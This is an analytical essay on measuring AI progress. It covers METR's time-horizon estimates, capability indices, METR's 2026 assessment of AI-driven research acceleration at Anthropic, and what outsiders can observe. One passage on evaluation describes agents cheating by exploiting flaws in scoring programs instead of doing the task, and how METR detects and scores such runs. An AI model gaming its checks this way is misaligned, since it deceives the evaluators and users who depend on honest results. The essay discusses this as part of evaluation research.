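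This criticism is stronger against the horizons than against their trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous forum author, found roughly this pattern after varying the assumptions about human times in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR used more skilled people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

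### The top of the range

METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR, 2025). In January 2026, METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR already described the new set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

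A model's horizon is hard to estimate when few tasks are difficult for it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. As a simplified example, suppose a model solves five out of ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 19% to 81%. If k is 1, those rates correspond to horizons of about 4 and 70 hours. Adding easier tasks would narrow the range only slightly, because the model solves nearly all of them. If the model solved all ten 16-hour tasks, the estimate of its horizon would have no upper limit.

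The interval for Opus 4.6 is also consistent with very different trends. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.6 came 14 months later. If its horizon was 5 hours, horizons had doubled every 4.8 months, but if it was 66 hours, they had doubled every 2.1 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may have been a statistical artefact. Joel Becker of METR told Sky News that staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was roughly on the existing trend at an 80% success rate. The 80% horizon depends more on shorter tasks, of which METR has many, so at least part of the jump at 50% was probably noise.

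Technical choices also matter more near the top of a test's range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Moving to the January task set had also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold.

Making a task ten times longer may also not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

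This does not explain why the trend sped up. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, so most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easy range, yet the horizon doubled only about every 6.3 months. The doublings after o1 should have been harder, but growth was faster, even if Opus 4.6's horizon was at the bottom of its interval.

Evaluators must also decide how to score cheating, where an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for cheating with AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and normally gives those runs no credit. Suppose an agent attempts twenty 16-hour tasks, solves eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating as failure, 57% if it discards those runs and 70% if it counts them as successes. With k at 1, the corresponding horizons are 11, 21 and 37 hours. Counting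 cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wanted the work done, but it may underestimate an agent that could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

METR can reduce most of this uncertainty only by adding longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to time. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the human timings for two of METR's three task sets took several researcher-years and are still incomplete. If five people each spent a 40-hour week on a task at $150 an hour, one task would cost $30,000. Fifty tasks would cost $1.5 million and take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every four months, tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later. Each attempt would then take two months, and timing fifty tasks would cost $12 million.

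On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If so, within a year METR will need tasks that take people about ten working weeks. The new tasks extend the range of the tests, but estimated human times are weaker evidence than measured ones.

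### The software around the model

A test score measures a model together with its scaffold, also called a harness. A language model only takes in text and produces text. The harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and stops the attempt when the budget runs out. It may also select what to keep when the record of earlier work becomes too long for the model to read at once. This selection matters little for a ten-minute task, but over thousands of steps, a harness that discards the wrong notes could make a model fail at work it could otherwise do.

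METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small group of practice tasks. According to the same forum discussion, METR also tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, and found no significant difference from its own harnesses. This result is reassuring about the older tasks but is weaker evidence about tasks that last weeks, where managing notes and budgets matters more.

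The choice of setup may also affect whether progress seems to be accelerating. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, and developers have not focused on training models to work this way. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mainly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers can use those checks to train models. Progress in other areas might therefore have accelerated less.

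Harnesses also make it harder to compare old and new models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness, and some other models were no longer publicly available.

### How out of date is a measurement?

If capability doubles every D months and a reliable measurement takes L months to arrive, true capability has grown by a factor of

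2^(L/D)

by the time anyone sees the result. L is the observation lag.

| Observation lag (L) | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months | D = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

METR says that evaluating a model usually takes at least one to two weeks, a delay that would hardly matter at recent rates of progress. But the full delay between a model's announcement and its published result is often longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and METR added it to its chart on 8 May. In August, METR still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Building harder tests takes even longer. More than six months passed between METR's warning in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable and its new report in November. If time horizons doubled every 3.6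 months, they would have grown about 3.4-fold in that time.

Forecasters can correct for a known lag when growth is steady. If D is four months and the data are six months old, they can multiply by 2.8. But D may change, and evidence of the change also arrives late. If D has already fallen to one month, the correct multiplier is 64, and a forecaster who used 2.8 would get a figure about 23 times too low.

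Nobody has shown that AI progress is anywhere near that fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a one-month doubling time after Mythos Preview's sudden improvement, but judges that the model was probably an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend.

Faster progress also shortens the useful life of a test. If k is 1 and a test's tasks are all the same length, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% as its horizon grows 81-fold, which takes 6.3 doublings. The test would distinguish between successive models for about 25 months if D is four months, but for only six months if D is one month. With a D of one month, a test that took a year to build could be too easy before anyone used it.

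This is only a rough guide because real tests contain tasks of varied difficulty. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 24% around the start of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, so that test lasted about as long as the guide suggests. Time Horizon 1.1 lasted a much shorter time because METR released it when the best models could already do most of its tasks.

### Joining tests together

A capabilities index avoids having to build one test that covers the whole range, because it puts easy and hard benchmarks on a single scale. The usual method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. In a simple version, a model with capability c should score

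1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where s sets how sharply the test separates models. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A computer chooses values for every model and every test so that the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible, then puts the results on a convenient scale.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model C scores 90% on a hard one. They have no test in common, but we can compare them through model B, which scores 98% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If s is 1 and the easy test has difficulty 0, A's capability is 2.2 and B's is 3.9. Because B scores 50% on the hard test, that test's difficulty is also 3.9, which puts C's capability at 6.1.

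The link is unreliable if one of the tests is nearly saturated. If B had scored 99% on the easy test instead of 98%, C would be at 6.8, and the gap between A and C would be almost a fifth larger. A few faulty questions could cause that one-point difference. A real index includes many models and tests, so single errors matter less, but it still needs enough models scored on both old and new tests.

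The method also assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. This works well if models that are better at mathematics are also better at everything else. But if developers improve models' programming much faster than their other skills, the index depends heavily on how many of its tests involve programming. An index can also rank two models correctly without showing how much more useful one is, because ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same difference in usefulness as ten points near the bottom.

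Converting index points into time horizons adds more uncertainty. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses a graph of Anthropic's internal scores to estimate a rise of about eight points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It converts this to 2.86 doublings, which would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to 87 hours. But Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, eight points would be only 1.6 doublings, and the 12-hour horizon would become 36 hours. METR's result of at least 16 hours is consistent with both estimates.

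Some evidence suggests that these conversions can be useful. Naam reports that Todd used AECI, Anthropic's internal index, to estimate that the best available models could do 30-to-40-hour tasks. If both figures are for 50% success, this is close to the working week reportedly measured with METR's new tasks. The conversion still assumes that the relationship between the two measures will hold for stronger models, which nobody can check until someone builds harder tasks.

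### Can people build better tests faster?

If AI speeds up research, it might speed up testing too. AI can already help with one expensive step, estimating how long tasks take people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates instead of measured times and finds that a single trend fits the results well from 2023 to 2026. But a good fit does not show that the estimates are correct, since they could all be too high or too low. The estimates are also least reliable for the tasks where testers need them most, which are long tasks that few people have done under timed conditions.

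AI is much less useful so far for designing the tests. In METR's November report, models proposed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so testers can't yet rely on them to mark work that depends on judgement. These results could change quickly, but for now they suggest that AI can speed up writing code and running tests more than deciding what to test, and that a testing organisation would still need people for the slowest part of the work.

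Another option is to use open-ended tasks, which have no pass mark. METR has proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve equal improvements on the same problem. The agent is better value than the expert only below that budget.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

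This approach avoids the ceiling that made the old time horizons unreliable, since a better agent can always try to make the program faster. It still requires knowing what people can do, and METR's estimate of human costs, which came from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, is very uncertain. One contest is also a narrow basis for judging AI research in general, and further improvements may become so difficult that even a much stronger agent makes only small gains.

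METR has begun to use a mixture of such tasks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and evaluated it on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. A few demanding tasks are quicker to update than more than two hundred, but they give a less precise trend and depend more on the testers' judgement.

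Companies can also measure AI on their own work, as OpenAI does when it estimates how often agents complete real research tasks. Researchers keep producing new problems, so such a test should not run out of hard tasks while people still have work that AI can't do. But the problems change from month to month, and someone has to estimate how long each would have taken a person. Only the company has the records needed to check the result.

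## Would outsiders see AI progress accelerate inside a company?

An AI company knows when each of its models finished training, how well it scored, and how many people, chips and AI agents contributed to it. Outsiders know only about the models it releases and the figures it publishes, so they could notice an acceleration months late or miss it altogether. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and compare it with what outsiders could see, and METR used this to estimate a roughly twofold speed-up. Outsiders had been able to see only part of that speed-up, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for it before METR published.

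### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude models for free.

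METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

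METR's broader judgement, based on everything its staff had seen, was that Anthropic's present pace on well-specified tasks is twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speed-up could plausibly be nearer 1.3-fold or threefold. These are tasks that a computer can mark, either automatically or with the help of a language model. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

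Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

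Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that their expectations biased their reading of the data, but the data are still ambiguous.

### Models that only Anthropic had seen

Much of the new information came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

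Mowshowitz points out that an analyst with only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Additional models help distinguish a single jump from sustained acceleration because the apparent acceleration from a jump shrinks over time. Suppose a company's index has been rising by 12 points a year when one unusually good model puts it 6 points above the trend. Growth then returns to 12 points a year. Six months after the jump, the index has gained 12 points in half a year, so growth seems to have doubled. After a year it has gained 18 points, which is 1.5 times the old rate, and after two years the apparent rate is only 1.25 times the old one.

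If growth had really doubled, the index would be 12 points above the old trend after one year and 24 points above it after two. The two explanations predict the same index at six months, but their predictions differ more with each later model. Anthropic had some later models that the public didn't.

The unreleased models had a smaller effect on the estimate itself. Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is well within METR's confidence interval, so anyone who believed Anthropic's published figure already had a fairly good estimate. Access to the internal models gave METR better grounds for thinking that the acceleration would last.

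Outsiders may also underestimate the models they can use. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies run their own models with far more computing power than their customers do. A company could therefore use a public model to produce research that no outsider could afford to reproduce.

### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic described the speed of its research in a public Risk Report in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

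METR also read a private version, whose central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

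A reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's wording may still have been literally true. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic's August statement compared its present pace with what it would have been without AI, so two people could agree on all the evidence and still report different speed-ups. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that extra help from AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if progress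 is 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.1 times if it is three times as fast. AI was already helping before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give somewhat higher figures.

The difference between "roughly two" and "less than two" could affect decisions, because companies attach commitments to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy.

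METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, in that time it made as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months. Anthropic cooperated and gave METR unusual access, but the public still learned about a possible warning sign only after the company had trained at least two more models.

### Most of the best evidence is missing

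METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose the redactions and explain whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR says that it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A table in the public version lists subjects METR could not discuss in full, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need much of this information to estimate r, the returns to research effort, and so judge whether the acceleration is likely to sustain itself. They can read METR's conclusion that it saw no strong diminishing returns, but they cannot repeat the analysis.

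Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, which is a good reason for more of them to see it.

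Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and an assessment of where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

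His argument is stronger for details of method than for summary figures. If Anthropic has found a much better way to train models, a description of it could help every competitor. Knowing that algorithmic efficiency had grown three or five times in a year would teach a competitor little about how to train a model, but it would help outsiders a great deal. Yet Anthropic's redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration itself. Anthropic might reply that competitors could learn even from summary figures how far ahead it was and where to look, but this is more a commercial reason than a safety one.

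Access also depended on Anthropic's continued cooperation. Halfway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. The public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which these ordinary pressures could affect, though none of this suggests that the findings are wrong.

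### How solid is the doubling?

METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers random variation in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR used other methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's progress hardly accelerated. A company trains few leading models each year, so adding or removing one, or moving the assumed date of the change in growth, can change the estimate a lot.

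In the example of the single jump, an analyst who dates the change just before the unusually good model finds a doubling after six months, while dating it just after that model shows no change in the growth rate. METR's comparison divides the record at October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An analyst who chooses the dividing date after looking at the scores is also more likely to find an acceleration, because random variation will make some dates look like turning points. Epoch AI reduces this problem by using a statistical criterion to choose between a straight line and a line with a single bend. The criterion penalises the bend for its added complexity, so Epoch AI adopts the bend only if it improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty.

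METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading. METR also thought Anthropic's growth might have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. A company catching up with its competitors will improve faster than the industry as a whole, but this source of faster improvement ends once it has caught up.

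METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, such as a switch to much larger models, had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. This is one of the clearest benefits of its access, because METR had records of something outsiders could only guess about. Compute still contributed to progress, since steady growth in it would help maintain the old pace, but METR had to look elsewhere to explain the acceleration.

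The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. Nobody can observe an Anthropic with the same staff and chips but no AI assistance, and METR described its figure as a guess with substantial uncertainty. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became more important later. If so, the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 includes an early period when AI may have mattered little and a later one when it mattered more. A forecaster who attributes the whole year's acceleration to AI and extrapolates from it would overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

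The finding may also not apply to less well-defined work, because AECI mostly measures tasks with checkable answers. Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI give some reason to doubt that it does, but they don't contradict METR because they concern a different company. Models could easily be improving twice as fast at solving well-specified problems but much less than twice as fast at deciding which problems to work on.

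In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes many of these limitations but still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, because nearly all of METR's estimates are above 1, METR ruled out the most obvious alternative cause, and Anthropic's private figures also suggested acceleration, although they came partly from the same data. The evidence is good that Anthropic's measured progress has accelerated, moderately good that AI is now an important cause, and weak on whether the acceleration is closer to 1.3-fold or threefold.

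### Why are productivity figures so much higher?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

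Even if the answers are accurate, the overall acceleration could be much smaller. If AI made researchers 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast. They might then have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the survey's small number of respondents, broad questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared non-public material for the May review too, including the survey questions and some results of its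 monitoring for signs of acceleration. The November assessment was an improvement because METR could examine the progress of the models themselves.

Honest answers can also be inflated. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and the value of the work. Suppose someone uses AI to make twenty charts in a day that would have taken a month by hand. They would have worked about twenty times as fast, but they would never have spent a month on those charts, so the gain in value is far smaller.

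Controlled studies avoid relying on people's impressions, but they have become harder to run. METR asked software developers to submit tasks, then randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought its estimate was probably too low. This kind of study may stop working when its results would matter most, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

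Another approach is to look at records of completed work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what the increase implied for researchers' total output. Assuming that a line of code was as useful as it had been before 2025, he found a gain of more than twofold under every standard economic model he tried. He presented this as his own opinion, noting that others at METR disagreed and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

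A common economic formula illustrates the reasoning. Suppose

research output = C^a × W^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, W is the amount of other work, and a is the importance of coding. If W stays the same and C rises eightfold, output doubles when a is one-third and rises 2.8-fold when a is one-half. But if AI writes code at twice the length needed, the useful amount has risen only fourfold, and the gains fall to 1.6-fold and twofold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code, which a count of lines cannot measure.

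Some informed outsiders give lower estimates. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of 2026. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered this equivalence very unlikely.

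| Estimate | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | How productive people feel with the best internal model |
| Anthropic's code records, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview | 4 times | How productive people feel with that model |
| Kwa | more than 2 times | A researcher's total output |
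| METR, October 2026 | 1.9 times | Growth of index scores compared with before October 2025 |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | 1.6 times | Speed of research engineering |

The estimates come from different months, but most of the differences between them are too large for timing to explain. The estimates get smaller as what they measure broadens from individual tasks to the progress of a whole company. The growth of index scores deserves the most weight in forecasting how soon better models will arrive, and the figures for individual productivity are useful as an early sign that this growth might change.

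### What outsiders could track

Companies already publish some measures of automation. Tom's Hardware reported several from Anthropic and noted that they were self-reported and unaudited. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures show how quickly AI is improving at particular parts of research, but Anthropic's overall progress plainly did not become 17 times faster between the two models.

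The share of research that AI leads covers more of the work. Anthropic put it at 26% in August. Todd, again quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But this share doesn't measure speed. If the 26% had previously taken 26% of researchers' time, and AI now did it instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%. An outsider would need to know both the share and how long projects take from start to finish.

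Revenue is easier to check than either, particularly once a company has to publish audited accounts. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company begins with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another begins with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated.

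Revenue also wouldn't reflect progress that a company keeps to itself. Customers pay for released models, so the three unreleased models in METR's assessment had earned Anthropic nothing directly. If a company kept its best model for research instead of selling it, its revenue could even grow more slowly while its research sped up.

Outsiders can track a company's computing power through chip purchases, construction sites and electricity use, which are hard to hide and show how large a training run the company could attempt. But METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so an outsider who knew exactly how much training compute Anthropic used would have seen nothing unusual. How a company divides its chips between training models, running experiments, running AI systems that do research and serving customers would be more informative, but a data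 centre looks much the same from outside for all of these uses.

Public discoveries are another possible sign of acceleration. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Such records measure useful results instead of test scores, and people outside AI companies can check many of these results. But outsiders would learn little from the records about a company that used its best models mainly to improve its own training methods and kept those methods secret.

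Companies would fill the largest gap if they regularly disclosed a few internal figures. A company could publish index scores for all its leading models, including unreleased ones, with the date each finished training. Outsiders could then calculate the growth rate and test different break dates. They would not learn what caused a change, but the company could keep its methods private. The scores would be more credible if an independent organisation ran the tests, since a company can choose tests on which its models do well.

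A legal requirement would stop companies from publishing only when it suited them, which matters while the American government is encouraging them to police themselves. Lawmakers would have to define what companies must report, and Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. If the definition were vague, a company asked for its "speed-up from AI" could defend almost any figure in the range from 1.6-fold to 12-fold.

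Some evidence will probably remain too sensitive to publish, so someone outside the company has to see it in private. Anthropic has committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, separately from METR's project, and McCandlish cites METR's work as an example of why they are useful. Evaluators who stayed all year could notice a change within weeks, whereas METR had to reconstruct one afterwards. The public would still have to rely on the evaluators' judgement if the company could redact their reports, and evaluators who were too critical could lose their position unless the law protected their access.

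Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then read what Anthropic removed and ask other experts to examine it, without giving it to competitors. But the report would describe Anthropic as it was in October 2026, and the company's research might have changed considerably by the time anyone in Congress read it.

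## What could people still observe once AI does the research?

If AI took over AI research completely and produced new systems faster than people could study them, people would fall behind much as they do in a one-page story that the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote for *Nature* (Chiang, 2000). The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" do all the important science and share it through direct links to their brains. Even the most brilliant humans find the translated versions puzzling.

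Human scientists in the story now interpret metahuman work. They decipher papers, take apart devices and monitor laboratories from a distance. For example, they detect puzzling neutrinos from a collider beneath the Gobi Desert, using a portable instrument that metahumans invented and that no human can explain either.

These scientists can still observe some things, though they have lost a great deal. They know that the collider exists, and experiments have confirmed one human interpretation of metahuman genetics research, although the papers were ten years old by then. A later blog post, 4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), calls their position "oddly familiar". Doctors were in a similar position with aspirin, which they prescribed for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

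### Four conditions of observation

To observe progress in the full sense, people need four things:

- Access: they can examine the system, its output or its effects.
- A measure: they have a test on which a more capable system gets a different result from a less capable one.
- Enough time: the result arrives before the systems have changed so much that it is no longer useful.
- Understanding: they can tell how the system works, or at least what its output means.

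Fast self-improvement directly reduces only the time people have to observe it. Measurements might be badly out of date when they arrived, but a series of them would still show that progress had been extremely fast.

Access to information about AI progress depends mainly on what companies and governments decide. Faster progress might make a company less willing to publish its models' scores, since its lead would be more valuable, but in that case secrecy, rather than speed itself, would keep people from seeing the scores.

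People could stop understanding the research even if progress were slow. A system that took 50 years to surpass every human mathematician might be just as hard to follow as one that took 50 days, although people would have more time to learn from it.

Once AI does the research, tests with a fixed set of questions stop being useful sooner, but some measures still work above human level. Chess engines have been far stronger than people for years, and programmers still rate them by having them play each other. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent scores about 76% against them. If each of ten new engines scored 76% against the one before, even someone who barely knew the rules could conclude from the results that the last was about 2,000 points stronger than the original.

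Genewein and colleagues suggest testing general systems beyond human level with competitions of this kind, with problems that AI systems set for one another, or with indirect measures such as gains in economic productivity. But they consider measuring general superhuman ability an unsolved problem. By their definition, a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, even if the experts worked on that single problem for ten years. Nobody could afford to run that comparison as a test. They add that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks.

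### Checking without understanding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work by hand, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer, even without knowing how someone found it.

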